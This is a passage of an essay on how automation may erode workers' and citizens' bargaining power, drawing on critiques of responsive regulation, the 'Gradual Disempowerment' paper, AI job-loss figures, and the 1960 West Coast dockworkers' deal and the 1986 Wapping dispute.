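*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they did not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough and that their proposals were unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection is strongest where a single group would help to write the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite mainly intended tripartism for enforcing laws that a legislature had already passed, and thought one group too narrow a base for making new ones. This suggests that an elected legislature should set the basic terms of a safety bargain, perhaps after a citizens' assembly, and that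 public interest groups should check that labs and officials keep them.

### If strikes lose their force

Workers could bargain with capitalists because they could stop production by striking. Automation may weaken that threat. Suppose a strike costs a firm $100,000 a day. If AI can do 70 percent of the work on its own, the same strike costs only $30,000. But if the AI's work is useless until a few employees have checked it, those employees can still stop production. Automation would then leave this power with fewer people, who might use it for themselves.

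*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI could weaken democracy. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less power to resist a government that ignored their votes.

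This has not happened yet. AI Directory cites a tracker that attributes just over 110,000 American job losses to AI, less than 0.1 percent of the workforce. The figure excludes people companies never hired, so it probably understates the change. But most of the economy would still stop without human labour.

Two earlier disputes suggest that timing matters. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast could still close the ports when they agreed to let employers mechanise. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered dockworkers. In London in 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company had already equipped a computerised plant at Wapping when more than 5,000 newspaper workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and kept printing, and the unions gave up after about a year.

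By analogy, people whose labour is losing its value should bargain while a strike would still hurt employers. They would do better to ask for something that does not depend on future strikes, such as shares in the companies or a legal right to enforce the terms, than for payments that an employer could stop once it no longer needed their labour.
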